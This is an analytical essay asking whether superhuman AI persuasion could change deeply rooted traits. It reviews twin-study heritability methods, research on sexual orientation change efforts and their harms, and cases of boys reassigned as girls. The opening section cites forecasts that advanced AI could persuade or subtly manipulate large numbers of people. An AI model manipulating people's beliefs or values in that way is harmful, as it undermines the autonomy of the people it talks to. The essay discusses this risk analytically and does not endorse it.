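# Limits of superhuman persuasion on deeply rooted human dispositions

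## The claim and the measures used to test it

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication. This includes deception but not force, drugs or surgery. Some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence expect advanced AI to be able to talk anyone into anything. Others reply that traits such as sexual orientation and personality have resisted decades of human efforts to change them, and may resist AI as well.

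On 25 October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a forecast that AI would achieve "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) pairs that post with one from October 2026, in which Elon Musk predicted that very persuasive superintelligences would win over a great many people at once, perhaps including him. Altman described a less overt version of the worry to the economist Tyler Cowen on the podcast Conversations with Tyler (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). If the whole world talks to one model, Altman said, the model might subtly convince people of something without anyone intending it. Cowen answered that, as a professor, he found people pretty hard to persuade.

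The strength of the claim depends on what "superhuman" means. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) ranks human persuaders in tiers, from the median person through the median professional to the very best, and reserves the word for systems meaningfully better than the very best on several important dimensions. Linch's examples are an AI that beats Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, and explicitly not a hypnosis machine. Finding one thing that no persuader can do would not refute this claim. The objection that people are stubborn is strongest against the bolder claim that AI could convince anyone of anything.

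### An exchange about parents and children

The reply appears in a forum discussion of an essay on economics, Kulveit's *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026). The essay criticises economists for carrying ordinary assumptions into a world with AGI, meaning AI with general abilities at or above the human level. One such assumption is that people have fairly stable preferences, whose origin is a question for some other discipline. Kulveit doubts that this would hold, and compares people in such a world to a five-year-old with her parents. The child has preferences, but her parents can usually change them, sometimes by coercing or manipulating her, but often only by pointing out consequences, working out what she would want if she thought further, or showing her something new. She also knows much less about the world than they do, and tends to take over their religion and their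 feelings about their country. Adults might be in her position when dealing with far more capable AI. Kulveit tentatively proposes a form of paternalism in which the law protects human minds from some kinds of interference.

A commenter on the forum objected that the comparison is wrong about parents. The commenter said that children's tastes influence what their parents buy and which films their parents see, and that children get those tastes more from friends and media than from their parents. The commenter also said that parental persuasion fails for many of the traits parents would most like to change. The main example was conversion therapy, the attempt to turn same-sex attraction into other-sex attraction. In the commenter's view, legislators ban it because it harms children, not because anyone fears it might work. The commenter also cited research on heritability, which is the share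 of the differences in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences, and argued that parents have very little control over a trait that is substantially heritable.

Kulveit and the commenter are partly discussing different preferences. Kulveit's examples are food, belief in God and patriotism, whereas the commenter's are sexual orientation and the broad character of a child. Both could be right about their own examples, in which case the comparison would hold for some preferences but not for others.

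The commenter also conceded that sufficiently advanced technology could persuade people into arbitrary things, and that some paternalism would then probably be necessary. But the commenter argued that this would happen too late to matter for the gravest risks, because by then humanity would have either suffered an AI catastrophe or made itself safe from one. This argument depends on timing, and it contradicts Altman's forecast that superhuman persuasion will arrive early. Linch moved slightly towards the commenter's view after reports in November 2026 of how fast AI was speeding up AI research, and came to think it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion would arrive before fully automated research.

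### The argument in premises

Unlike the commenter, many people who make the reply want it to show that persuasion can never change some parts of a person. The full argument needs the following steps.

1. Determined people, with years of time and great power over their subjects, have tried to change certain traits, above all sexual orientation, and have failed.
2. Differences between people in such traits, and in personality and values, go partly with genes and hardly at all with the home in which they grew up, so even parents have little control over them.
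3. Adults' personality and values stay fairly stable over the years.
4. If strong human efforts cannot change a trait, then no communication can, however skilled the persuader.
5. Therefore some parts of a person lie beyond the reach of even a superhuman persuader.
6. The dangerous uses of AI persuasion require changes in exactly those parts.
7. Therefore superhuman persuasion is much less dangerous than people like Altman and Linch suppose.

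Steps 1 to 3 are claims about the record, and evidence can settle them for each trait separately. They may hold for one trait and not another, so failures to change sexual orientation do not justify a conclusion about political values. The argument depends most on step 4. When a therapist fails to change a patient, the cause may be the trait itself or the therapist's ignorance of how to change it, and the failure alone does not show which. The commenter, who expects technology to overcome the obstacle eventually, rejects step 4. A reader could also accept steps 1 to 5 but doubt step 6, and still think the danger as great as ever, because an AI could trick an official into handing over a password without changing the official's personality.

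### What a persuader might change

Testing the argument requires distinguishing between dispositions, values, attitudes, beliefs and acts. Ruth, a fictional teacher, is attracted to men and worries easily. These are dispositions, lasting tendencies to feel, want or react in a certain way. When security and achievement conflict, she chooses security, whether at work, with money or when voting. Her preference for security is a value, a broad goal that a person ranks by importance and applies across situations. She opposes a chemical plant proposed for a site outside her town. Her opposition is an attitude, an unfavourable view of one particular thing. She thinks the plant would poison the river, which is a belief, something she takes to be true. She signed a petition against the plant, which is an act.

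Now suppose that someone convinces Ruth, truthfully or not, that the plant will discharge nothing into the river. Her belief changes, her attitude may soften, and she may not sign the next petition, but she worries as easily as before and still puts security first. A clever persuader would even use these traits, by telling her that the town will go bankrupt without the plant. Kulveit makes the general point that preferences depend on a person's picture of the world, so whoever controls the picture can redirect the preferences without changing anything deeper. Linch also counts direct attempts to influence preferences, emotions, self-identity or attention as persuasion. Such attempts would target Ruth's values and perhaps her dispositions. An experiment that shows changes in beliefs and actions therefore leaves open whether values and dispositions can change.

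### The twin method

The claim that genes matter and homes hardly do comes mostly from studies of twins. Identical twins (monozygotic, or MZ) start life with the same DNA. Fraternal twins (dizygotic, or DZ) share on average half of the genetic variation that makes people differ. Researchers measure a trait in many pairs of both kinds and calculate how strongly the twins in a pair correlate. They then divide the differences between people into three shares that add up to one:

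- h², heritability, the share that goes with genetic differences;
- c², the shared environment, meaning influences that make children who grow up in the same home more alike;
- e², everything else, from separate friends and accidents to errors of measurement.

Identical twins resemble each other through all of their genes and through their common home, so their correlation is rMZ = h² + c². Fraternal twins have the home in common but only half the genetic variation, so rDZ = ½h² + c². Subtracting one equation from the other leaves half of h², and a little rearranging gives the formulas of the geneticist Douglas Falconer, which Chen, Moraczewski and Taylor (2025), in *Improving accuracy and precision of heritability estimation in twin studies*, set out in this form:

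h² = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

c² = 2rDZ − rMZ

e² = 1 − rMZ

Suppose that identical twins correlate at 0.45 on a personality scale and fraternal twins at 0.22. Then h² = 2 × (0.45 − 0.22) = 0.46, c² = 0.44 − 0.45 = −0.01, and e² = 0.55. A share of the differences cannot be negative, and a value this close to zero may be due to chance, so researchers would normally treat it as zero. A little under half of the differences between people on this scale are associated with genes and the rest with influences that twins do not share, while the method detects no effect of the shared home. By contrast, twins of both kinds nearly always have the same native language, so both correlations for native language would be close to 1, which makes h² about 0 and c² about 1.

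The personality figures in the example are close to real ones. *Missing compared to what?* (Feldman and Ramachandran, 2018) quotes a review that put the heritability of extraversion at about 0.4. It also cites a survey of 2,748 twin publications, covering almost 18,000 traits of all kinds, in which h² averaged 0.49 and c² averaged 0.17.

These results depend on assumptions, and the formulas magnify the error when one fails, because they double the gap between the two correlations. *How to estimate heritability* (Barry, Walker and colleagues, 2022) lists the main assumptions. The first is that the home affects identical and fraternal pairs to the same degree. If parents treat identical twins more alike because they know them to be identical, and this raises the twins' correlation from 0.40 to 0.45, the heritability in the example comes out at 0.46 instead of 0.36. Some researchers have tested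 this first assumption with twins whose parents were mistaken about which kind they were, and according to the forum essay *Heritability*, such tests generally support it as reasonable. The second assumption is that parents paired up at random with respect to the trait. If people tend to have children with partners who resemble them in the trait, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genetic variation, and the method wrongly attributes some of the genetic influence to the home. The third is that twins resemble the rest of the population in the trait.

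The simple formulas also assume that the effects of genes add up. If some genes matter only in combination, fraternal twins are less than half as alike as identical twins, because they share only about a quarter of the gene pairs. The calculation then overstates the additive part of heritability and pushes c² down, even below zero, which can hide a real effect of the home. If the same upbringing affects children differently according to their genes, the simplest analysis also attributes the result to genes.

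Feldman and Ramachandran argue that parents pass on habits and outlook as well as DNA, and that this cultural inheritance can be mistaken for genetic inheritance. When geneticists included it in their models of IQ, heritability estimates fell from as high as 0.75 to between 0.29 and 0.42. Unreliable tests can cause the opposite error. People answer the same questionnaire differently from one day to the next, and the standard method counts that noise in e², the estimate for nonshared environment. Chen and colleagues argue that the noise should be estimated separately, and that counting it in e² can make heritability look too low. These problems make the findings less precise, but not worthless.

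Age also matters for Kulveit's five-year-old, because the shared environment usually has more influence on a trait measured in childhood than on the same trait measured in adulthood. Parents may have a good deal of influence over a small child, but much of it may fade once she leaves home.

Heritability describes differences within one population, under its current environments. It cannot be used to predict what a new intervention would do, and Feldman and Ramachandran stress that this holds whether the figure is 5% or 95%. A small c² has a similar limit because it reflects only the homes in the sample. *Heritability* points out that a parent with extraordinary skill at changing children would be too rare to show up in it. A technology that no family has yet used would not show up either.

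### Stability and the size of a change

The claim that adults stay much the same rests on rank-order stability, the correlation between people's scores on a trait at two times, which measures how closely they keep their places relative to one another. If four people score 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a scale of conscientiousness, and 30, 40, 50 and 60 ten years later, the correlation is 1, although each person has changed by ten points. The correlation can therefore be high even when everyone has changed a lot in the same direction. The data also come from people leading ordinary lives, most of whom nobody was trying to change.

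Studies of deliberate attempts at change usually report the effect size d, which is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If patients average 46 on an anxiousness scale after therapy, an untreated group averages 50, and the standard deviation is 10, then d = 0.4 in favour of the therapy. If scores follow a bell curve, the average patient is less anxious than about 66% of the untreated group. Some studies have no untreated group and compare the same people before and after treatment. Their d is harder to interpret, because people tend to seek help when they feel at their worst, and many would have improved without it.

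Experiments on political persuasion mostly report percentage-point shifts, the change in average agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people how far they agreed with a stance on British policy, had them discuss it by text with a human or an AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and asked again. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something neutral. Elite competitive debaters moved agreement by 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters. An average shift of eight points could mean that everyone moved by eight, or that one person in ten moved by eighty and the others didn't move. Comparing a shift with results from therapy requires dividing it by the standard deviation of the answers. If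 that were 30 points, the debaters' 8.3 points would be a d of about 0.28. Even then, the comparison would be between a change in attitude to one policy and a change in a lasting tendency to worry.

Most of these numbers are based on what people report about themselves. This introduces little bias when a stranger asks about a tax, but a great deal when a patient's therapist, parents and church all hope to hear that the patient has changed.

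## Attempts to change adults' sexual orientation

Sexual orientation is the main example used to support the claim that persuasion cannot change some parts of a person. For about a century, doctors, churches and the people concerned have tried to turn same-sex attraction into other-sex attraction. Psychologists call these attempts sexual orientation change efforts, whether they involve therapy, religious practice or private struggle. People disagree about the results largely because they define success differently. A man who desires only men may stop having sex with them, marry a woman and call himself heterosexual. His behaviour and identity have changed, but his attraction, the lasting disposition, has not.

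### Methods and subjects

The American Psychological Association's task force report *Appropriate Therapeutic Responses to Sexual Orientation* (2009) includes a history of these efforts. Sigmund Freud described only one deliberate attempt to change a patient's orientation, in 1920. The patient was a young woman whose parents had brought her for treatment against her will. He failed and concluded that such attempts would probably fail in general. Later psychoanalysts, especially in the United States, were more hopeful. They regarded homosexuality as abnormal, blamed it on family dynamics and tried to treat it.

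In the 1960s behaviour therapists added aversion therapy, which pairs an unwanted desire with something unpleasant. When a patient became aroused by erotic images of his own sex, the therapist might give him an electric shock, make him vomit with a drug or have him snap an elastic band against his wrist. Gentler methods included hypnosis, lessons in dating and assertiveness, and masturbation exercises meant to attach arousal to new fantasies. Aversion therapy shows how far therapists were willing to go, but one can infer little from its failure about what talking could achieve, because punishing arousal is not a form of persuasion.

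The American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its manual of mental disorders in 1973, and published trials soon became rare. Religious programmes offering support groups, prayer, faith healing and pastoral counselling became more prominent. Most attempts now involve no therapist. Lefevor, Rosik and colleagues (2026), in *A Preregistered, Prospective, Longitudinal Examination...*, cite a 2015 survey by Dehlin and colleagues of current and former members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, the Mormon church. In that survey, individual effort, personal righteousness and church counselling were all more common than psychotherapy. Private effort can mean praying for change, keeping strict rules about sex, avoiding attractive people and punishing oneself for unwanted thoughts.

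Many people undergo change efforts for years. Meyer and Blosnich (2022), in a commentary on the paper *Absence of behavioral harm following non-efficacious sexual orientation change efforts*, collect figures on how long these efforts last and how often people repeat them. In one study, participants had gone through an average of three separate episodes, each lasting between a week and four and a half years. In another, the mean duration was 4.7 years. Of 910 Canadians who had experienced change efforts, 30% reported more than five attempts. Kinitz, Salway and colleagues (2021), in *The scope and nature of sexual orientation and gender identity and expression change efforts*, cite American estimates that between 7% and 18% of people who are not heterosexual have been through change efforts, about half of them as children or adolescents.

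Some subjects took part under pressure. The early trials included men whom courts had sent for treatment after convictions for homosexual acts. The New York psychologists Ariel Shidlo and Michael Schroeder later surveyed 202 gay men and lesbians who had gone through counselling programmes. *Jesus can make you straight* (Windy City Times, 2001) quotes an interview in which Schroeder described students at religious universities who said they had to undergo therapy to finish their degrees or keep their financial aid. Some said they had misled their therapists to get through. In Shidlo and Schroeder's 2002 paper, roughly 24% of respondents felt that others had imposed the effort to change on them. Such subjects have little motivation to change and a strong motive to report that they have changed. But most subjects of recent studies are volunteers with strong religious reasons for wanting to change,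 so a lack of motivation cannot explain why so many of them fail.

### The early trials

The task force searched for peer-reviewed studies in English from 1960 to 2007 and included 55. Only six were randomized experiments, all from the earlier decades. The early studies had about nine subjects on average, nearly all white men, and as many as 74% dropped out of some studies. In one study of 23 men, seven refused treatment, two dropped out, and eight gave readings before treatment that were too inconsistent to use, which left six.

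Unlike most later research, many of these trials measured arousal directly. A gauge recorded changes in penile circumference while the subject looked at pictures of nude men or women. This method relies less on the subject's honesty than a questionnaire does, but some men can deliberately suppress or produce a response, and others do not respond to anything in a laboratory.

Only one experiment compared treated men with untreated men. In 1974 Tanner gave electric shocks to eight men and no treatment to another eight. Eight weeks later the treated men responded less to pictures of men, although not all of them had changed. They did not respond more to pictures of women, though they reported more fantasies about women. They had sex with men as often as before and with women more often.

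Other trials produced a similar pattern. A 1977 review by Adams and Sturgis, summarised by the American Psychological Association task force, covered seven controlled studies with 179 subjects. Same-sex arousal fell in 34% of subjects, and 18% reduced their same-sex behaviour. Other-sex arousal rose in 26%, but only 8% went on to have sex with the other sex. Most of these studies compared one treatment with another, so the 34% may include men who would have changed anyway. Results looked better in studies with weaker designs, with arousal falling in 50% of subjects in the uncontrolled group studies and 68% in the least rigorous ones. If the treatments were producing the change, it should not have been half as common in the better-designed studies.

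Some of the apparent successes were probably a general loss of sexual response. In experiments by the psychiatrist Nathaniel McConaghy, aversion therapy also reduced some men's response to pictures of women and increased a few men's response to pictures of men. Subjects' reports did not always match the gauge readings. In a small study of masturbation exercises, all four men reported less attraction to men immediately afterwards. The gauge readings confirmed a short-term change in one of them and showed that another had become more aroused by men.

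Men who were attracted to both sexes at the outset changed more than men who were attracted only to men. In a 1969 study by Bancroft, each man had at least 30 sessions in which the therapist gave him electric shocks whenever he responded to pictures of nude men. Three of the men attracted to both sexes had a lasting reduction in their interest in men, but Bancroft found no lasting change in those attracted only to men. Treatment may have helped some men favour an attraction they already had, but there was little evidence that it could create a new one.

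The task force concluded that lasting change was uncommon and that people were unlikely to reduce same-sex attraction or increase other-sex attraction through such efforts. It could not say whether recent methods worked because nobody had tested them rigorously.

### Memory and selection

After 1999 several researchers instead asked people who had already been through a change effort how they felt now and how they had felt before. The best known was the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer, who had been central to the 1973 decision to stop classifying homosexuality as a disorder. According to CBS News, Spitzer began as a sceptic and did not offer such therapy. The article *Sexual Reorientation?* describes his great difficulty finding subjects and the help he got from ex-gay ministries and an association of therapists who treated homosexuality as a disorder. The final sample was 143 men and 57 women,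 each of whom gave a 45-minute telephone interview. Baptist Press reported that, to qualify, they had to describe at least a minimal change towards heterosexuality that had lasted five years or more.

Spitzer compared what participants said about the year before therapy with what they said about the year before the interview. A majority described a move from mainly or only homosexual to mainly or only heterosexual, but few described a complete change. When the study appeared in 2003, Spitzer took it as evidence that the therapy sometimes worked. The blog Box Turtle Bulletin (2007) later quoted remarks to The New York Times in which Spitzer suspected that change was very rare: "Is it 1 percent, 2 percent? I don't think it's 10 percent."

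In 2012 Spitzer wrote to the journal that had published the study and conceded that the critics had been largely right. The study's fatal flaw was that it could not distinguish true reports of change from self-deception or lies. Spitzer apologised to gay people for making unproven claims, and to anyone who had wasted time and energy on therapy because of those claims. The journal did not retract the paper, as Retraction Watch reported in *Controversial homosexuality "reparative therapy" paper staying put despite author's regrets*.

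Shidlo and Schroeder presented their survey in 2001, the same year Spitzer first announced his interview results. They had used the internet and letters to groups that promoted the therapy to find people who had tried to change. According to the Windy City Times, only 6 of the 202 (3%) had achieved what the two psychologists called a heterosexual shift. Spitzer had interviewed only people who reported change, and unsurprisingly most of them reported a good deal of it. If 1,000 people try to change and 20 believe they have succeeded, a survey of only those 20 will find a success rate of 100%. The 3% figure may be too low, though, because the respondents were gay men and lesbians, and someone who had stopped identifying as gay would have been less likely to take part.

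The sociologist Donald Paul Sullins defends these efforts mainly on that second point, that surveys of people who identify as lesbian, gay or bisexual leave out anyone who has succeeded in giving up that identity. In *What Sexual Orientation Change Efforts Change* (2024), he therefore analysed a survey that had recruited men through therapy networks and religious organisations. Of 72 American men who had completed a change effort, 23 (32%) reported moving from the homosexual side to the heterosexual side of the Kinsey scale, which runs from exclusively heterosexual to exclusively homosexual. Fifty-two reported at least some movement towards heterosexuality, 16 reported none, and four reported moving the other way.

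The men were very religious, with 83% attending services at least weekly. Their behaviour had changed much more than their attraction. All 23 who reported the large shift said they now almost never had sex with men. Their fantasies about men had become less frequent but had not disappeared, and they did not have sex with women significantly more often than before. Only two of the 72 reported going from exclusively homosexual to exclusively heterosexual, and Sullins grants that they may have misunderstood the question. Sullins writes that if a change of orientation means a complete reversal of physical arousal, the data are compatible with none of the men having changed. Sullins thinks this definition is too narrow and argues that for a devout man, the ability to resist a desire may be the change that matters. That may describe what the men wanted, but a man who resists a desire still has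 it, so his success is not evidence that persuasion can remove the desire.

The 32% also depends on the men's memories. In a single questionnaire, they rated both their current attraction and their attraction six months before they sought help. The American Psychological Association task force lists several reasons to distrust such comparisons. People tend to describe their present selves as better than their past selves, and to report a change they have been led to expect. They also tend to exaggerate the benefits of anything that took much effort, especially if it was unpleasant. Sullins objects that nobody applies this suspicion to people who come out as gay after years of marriage. The objection has some force, since memory is no more reliable in one direction than in the other, but few people who come out have spent years in a programme whose success they hoped to report.

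Sullins (2026), in *Sex Differences in Reported Effectiveness and Psychosocial Effects of Therapy-Assisted Sexual Orientation Change*, surveyed 183 people who already reported less same-sex attraction or behaviour than before, or who no longer identified as gay. The sample cannot show how often people succeed, because it excluded those who failed. Respondents also rated their same-sex attraction from 1 to 7 for the time in their lives when it was strongest and for the past year, so ordinary fluctuation can look like lasting change. A man whose attraction varies between 3 and 7 from year to year, with no long-term trend, would rate his peak at 7. If he answered the survey in a year when he was at 3, he would count as having shifted from high attraction to low.

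Even in this sample, 41 of the 101 men who had once felt strong attraction to men still did. Unlike most earlier studies, the survey also included people who had never had therapy. Twelve of 22 men without therapy (55%) had shifted from high attraction to low, compared with 8 of 26 (31%) who had been in therapy aimed at changing their attraction. The difference was not statistically significant, and men with more persistent attractions may have been more likely to seek therapy. But among men who reported change, those in therapy had done no better than the others. Women reported much larger changes. Of the 50 who had once felt strong attraction to women, 44 reported low attraction in the past year. These 44 included 24 of the 25 women who had received some form of orientation therapy. Only five women in the comparison had never had any therapy, so the survey provides little evidence about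 therapy's effect on women.

### Following people over time

Two Christian psychologists, Stanton Jones and Mark Yarhouse, avoided relying on memory by asking people in religious programmes about their attraction at the start and again later, over about seven years. Sullins summarises their result as a gradual increase in heterosexual attraction and fantasy for just over half of 63 participants. Lefevor and colleagues, including Yarhouse, say that some individuals reported change but appear to be a minority. The two summaries may differ because they count different things as change. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the same people would have changed without the programmes. The changes seem to have come mostly when people first started trying to change.

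Lefevor and colleagues designed their study to correct such weaknesses. The five researchers included conservatives and liberals, religious and nonreligious people, and heterosexual and LGBTQ+ people, and they disagreed about change efforts. They registered their questions and planned analyses in advance, which made it harder to choose the results they liked. They surveyed current and former Latter-day Saints in 2022 and again in 2024. All the participants were adults living in the United States, and nearly all were white. Of the 567 people who took the first survey, 322 took the second, and 315 gave usable answers about change efforts both times.

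About three quarters had tried to change at some point in their lives. The researchers counted people as currently trying if they were still doing so or had stopped within the past year. Forty-three of the 315 met that definition in 2022, and only 16 of them still met it in 2024. The researchers did not ask why the others had stopped, but they may have given up because nothing changed, because the effort hurt them or because their lives had moved on.

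Participants rated their sexual attraction to men and to women separately on a seven-point scale from none to very strong, and rated sexual aversion on the same scale. They also reported how often they had had sex with men and with women in the past year, on a nine-point scale. At the start, same-gender attraction averaged 6.1 among those trying to change their orientation and 6.0 among the others, both of which correspond to strong attraction. The average changes over the next two years were as follows.

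| Measure | Trying in 2022 (39 people) | Not trying in 2022 (226 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Same-gender attraction | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Other-gender attraction | −0.02 | +0.18 |
| Same-gender aversion | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Other-gender aversion | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| Same-gender sexual behaviour | +0.42 | +0.46 |
| Other-gender sexual behaviour | +0.03 | −0.15 |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. The largest, in other-gender attraction, favoured the people who were not trying to change (d = 0.25). The only clear change was that both groups had more sex with their own gender than before. The groups also did not differ in how many people had gone up, gone down or stayed the same.

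With only 39 people trying to change, the study could still have missed a small or rare effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference in same-gender attraction, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, runs from 0.2 of a step in the desired direction to 0.3 of a step in the opposite direction. This makes a substantial average effect unlikely. But if two of the 39 had dropped three steps each and the rest had stayed the same, the average would have fallen by only 0.15, which the study could easily have missed.

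The study also mainly compares current with former attempts, because most people in the comparison group had tried to change at some earlier time. If change comes soon after a person first tries, as it seemed to for Jones and Yarhouse's subjects, many participants could have experienced it before 2022. Most participants already identified as LGBTQ+, so the sample probably included few people who believed they had become heterosexual. The researchers also knew little about how intensively anyone was trying, and 43% of the original sample did not return. Even so, this is better evidence than the recall surveys. The team's members had different hopes for the outcome, and they calculated change from two reports of participants' current feelings, so participants did not have to say whether they had changed.

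### Change that nobody steers

Some people's attractions shift without any attempt to change them, which psychologists call sexual fluidity. The American Psychological Association task force cites the work of Lisa Diamond, one of the best-known researchers on fluidity, for the idea that attraction to men and attraction to women can exist fairly independently of each other. A woman can become more attracted to men without becoming less attracted to women. The Kinsey scale can't show this because it places the two attractions at opposite ends of a single line, so a gain in one looks like a loss in the other.

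Fluidity makes reports of successful therapy harder to interpret. Suppose a bisexual woman joins a religious programme and finds two years later that she is more attracted to men. She may credit the programme, although the same thing might have happened without it. Sullins notes that women's attractions are generally more fluid than men's, which could help explain why the women in the 2026 survey reported so much more change. Lefevor and colleagues suggest that some changes people attribute to their efforts are shifts within a fluid or bisexual orientation. Other people who report change may have revised how they see themselves, or only stopped having sex with people of their own gender.

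Attraction can therefore change in adults, but there seems to be no known method for moving it in a chosen direction. It may shift for reasons that no conversation could influence, or it may respond to experiences that a persuader could arrange if anyone understood them.

### Evidence of harm

The forum commenter who raised conversion therapy said that legislators ban it because it harms children. Lefevor and colleagues report that 27 American states have banned therapists from trying to change the orientation of minors. There is direct evidence of harm from aversion therapy. Bancroft reported that half of the 16 men who received shocks suffered harmful effects, including depression, anxiety, impotence and thoughts of suicide. In another trial, one of 46 men lost all sexual feeling and dropped out.

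Most of the evidence on talking therapies and religious efforts comes from surveys taken at a single point in time. In several countries, people who have been through change efforts report more depression, self-injury and suicidal behaviour than other non-heterosexual people. Meyer and Blosnich describe one of the strongest of these studies, which they and others published in 2020. In its nationally representative American sample, people who had experienced change efforts had twice the odds of having ever considered suicide, and 88% higher odds of having made an attempt that caused minor injury.

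The efforts may not have caused the distress. A family that sends a teenager to a therapist to become heterosexual may also reject the teenager in other ways, and a young person who is already in despair may be more likely to seek change. Sullins (2022), to which Meyer and Blosnich were replying, reanalysed the same sample of 1,518 people and looked at their current condition. Those who had been through change efforts were no worse off than the others on any measure, including suicide attempts in the past year, although they had experienced more childhood adversity and discrimination. Sullins also argued that much of the suicidal behaviour in the 2020 analysis had occurred before the change efforts.

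Meyer and Blosnich accept that their study could not establish whether change efforts or suicidality came first. They reply that Sullins could not either, because the survey recorded only the age at which the last effort took place. A man who began therapy at 16, attempted suicide at 17 and last had therapy at 19 would count as suicidal before therapy. The past year was also the wrong period to examine, because the average respondent who had been through change efforts had last done so at 18 and was about 33 when interviewed. Finally, some of Sullins's calculations adjusted for psychological distress. If change efforts lead to suicide attempts by causing distress, that adjustment removes the effect under study.

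The two-year study adds some evidence on the order of events, but not enough to settle the cause. In 2022, people who were trying to change scored 9.7 on a depression scale from 0 to 27, compared with 6.9 for the others. They also reported lower well-being and worse general health. By 2024 most of them had stopped trying, and the differences in well-being and general health were no longer significant. The first group still had a higher depression score, 7.8 compared with 5.9, though Lefevor and colleagues note that both scores fell in the range for mild depression. The first group also still reported less support from friends. The groups did not differ in suicidality in either year. Lefevor and colleagues conclude that trying to change can damage health, but they had no measurements from before anyone began.

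Some participants say they benefited. Jones and Yarhouse found no harm on average among their religious subjects, and respondents to Sullins's 2026 survey reported on average that their psychological problems had eased. But people hurt by a programme are unlikely to answer an invitation from its supporters, so the same selection that inflates reports of success can hide harm. It is reasonable to conclude that these efforts harm some people and that their average effect is uncertain. The bans don't depend on a precise estimate, because for children even a modest risk of harm outweighs the benefit of a treatment that rarely works.

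### How much the failures prove

No study reviewed here documents a lasting change from exclusive same-sex to exclusive other-sex attraction with evidence beyond self-report. Smaller shifts are more common, particularly among women and people initially attracted to both sexes, but they are hard to distinguish from spontaneous change. This supports a modest version of the first premise: the methods used so far rarely, if ever, produce the intended change, even in people who badly want it.

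The failure of past attempts to change adults' sexual orientation does not show that such a change is impossible. The only trial with an untreated control group involved 16 men, and the American Psychological Association task force found no rigorous trial of any method after 1981. Therapists tried for decades but ran few careful experiments that others could build on. They also seem to have misunderstood what they were treating. They blamed family dynamics, trauma or a fear of the other sex, but later research did not support the theories about family and trauma. A treatment aimed at the wrong cause would probably fail even if the trait could change.

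## What upbringing and schooling can instil

Therapists who tried to change adults' sexual orientation usually began long after the attraction had formed. Parents begin at birth, control most of what a small child sees and hears, and have nearly two decades of influence. If communication can set a lasting disposition at all, it is most likely to do so in childhood. Kulveit's comparison between people facing advanced AI and a five-year-old with her parents also depends on how much parents and schools can shape a person, and how much of that lasts into adulthood.

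### Boys whom doctors reassigned as girls

Between about 1960 and 2000, many American doctors believed that a boy without a normal penis would be happier as a girl. Surgeons removed his testes and gave him female-looking genitals, and his parents gave him a girl's name and raised him as a daughter. HeraldNet's *Gender identity intrinsic, study says* traces the practice partly to the psychologist John Money, who held that children acquire their gender identity from their environment. The upbringing, unlike the surgery, was an attempt at persuasion, and an unusually thorough one, using words, example and expectation to shape the child.

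The best-known case is that of David Reimer, a Canadian who lost his penis in a surgical accident as a baby. On the advice of the psychologist John Money, his parents agreed to reassignment when he was 17 months old and raised him as a girl. Money presented the case as a success, but Reimer went back to living as a male in his teens and later married a woman. Milton Diamond and Keith Sigmundson published the true outcome in 1997. Susan Bradley and colleagues described a second case in 1998, in which a child had a similar accident and was reassigned as a girl at seven months. At 26 this patient still identified and lived as a woman, in line with her upbringing, but was attracted mainly to women.

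Most other cases involve cloacal exstrophy, a rare defect of the pelvis that leaves genetic males with little or no penis. *Discordant sexual identity in some genetic males with cloacal exstrophy* (Reiner and Gearhart, 2004) assessed all 16 such patients at one clinic, aged 5 to 16. Doctors had reassigned 14 of them as girls at birth. The parents of the other two had refused, and those two still lived as boys. Eight of the 14 declared themselves male during the study. At the last assessment, six of the 14 were living as boys, five were living as girls, and three had an unclear identity. All 16 patients had moderately or markedly male-typical interests. According to HeraldNet, four of the eight who declared themselves male did not know about their surgery, so those four were probably not just reacting to learning about it.

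Findings on identity are more mixed in other series. In a nationwide survey of Japanese patients, *The current profile of persistent cloaca and cloacal exstrophy in Japan*, 21 of 91 genetic males had grown up as girls. Only four of the 21 changed to male in adolescence, though some of the others may have been too young to have done so yet. Meyer-Bahlburg's review *Gender identity outcome in female-raised 46,XY persons with penile agenesis* (2005) also concluded that hormones before birth do not fully determine gender identity. Doctors have nevertheless largely stopped reassigning such boys as girls. *Updates on the Care of Cloacal Exstrophy* cites one institution where the share of boys with that condition who were reassigned fell from 54% between 1985 and 1992 to 6% between 2001 and 2008.

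There is much less evidence on attraction than on identity. Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *Sexual Orientation, Controversy, and Science*, found only seven published cases that reported attraction: Reimer, Bradley's patient and five people with cloacal exstrophy. All seven were attracted only or mainly to females. If upbringing decided whom people desire, most of them should have been attracted to males, as most people raised as girls are. The sample is small and has other weaknesses. One of the seven was only 11, the reports on two others give no age, and six of the seven already identified as male. Several patients who still lived as female would not discuss their attractions. Bailey and colleagues suspect that these patients were also attracted to women, but there are no data to confirm this.

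The seven cases are limited evidence about upbringing because the children had working testes in the womb, so their brains developed under male-typical levels of testosterone. In rats, mice and ferrets, depriving males of testosterone early in development, or giving it to females, drastically alters their adult sexual behaviour. If something similar happens in humans, the parents were working against a process that began before birth. The cases suggest that raising a boy as a girl cannot reliably undo that process, but they do not show what upbringing could do where development before birth had left the outcome more open.

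People with complete androgen insensitivity are the natural comparison because they have male chromosomes but their cells cannot respond to testosterone. They are usually attracted to men, but they also usually grow up as girls, so either hormones or upbringing could explain this. Hormones alone do not determine attraction, however. Girls with congenital adrenal hyperplasia are exposed to high testosterone in the womb, and as women they are more often attracted to women than other women are, yet most report only heterosexual attractions. No comparable group of girls with typical hormones has grown up as boys, so the reassignment cases provide little evidence about women.

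Bailey and colleagues infer that if male attraction to women is so hard to alter after birth, male attraction to men must be equally hard to change. This inference goes beyond the seven cases, but the upbringing of most gay men supports it. They grew up with heterosexual parents, among people who expected them to marry women, and this expectation did not make them desire women.

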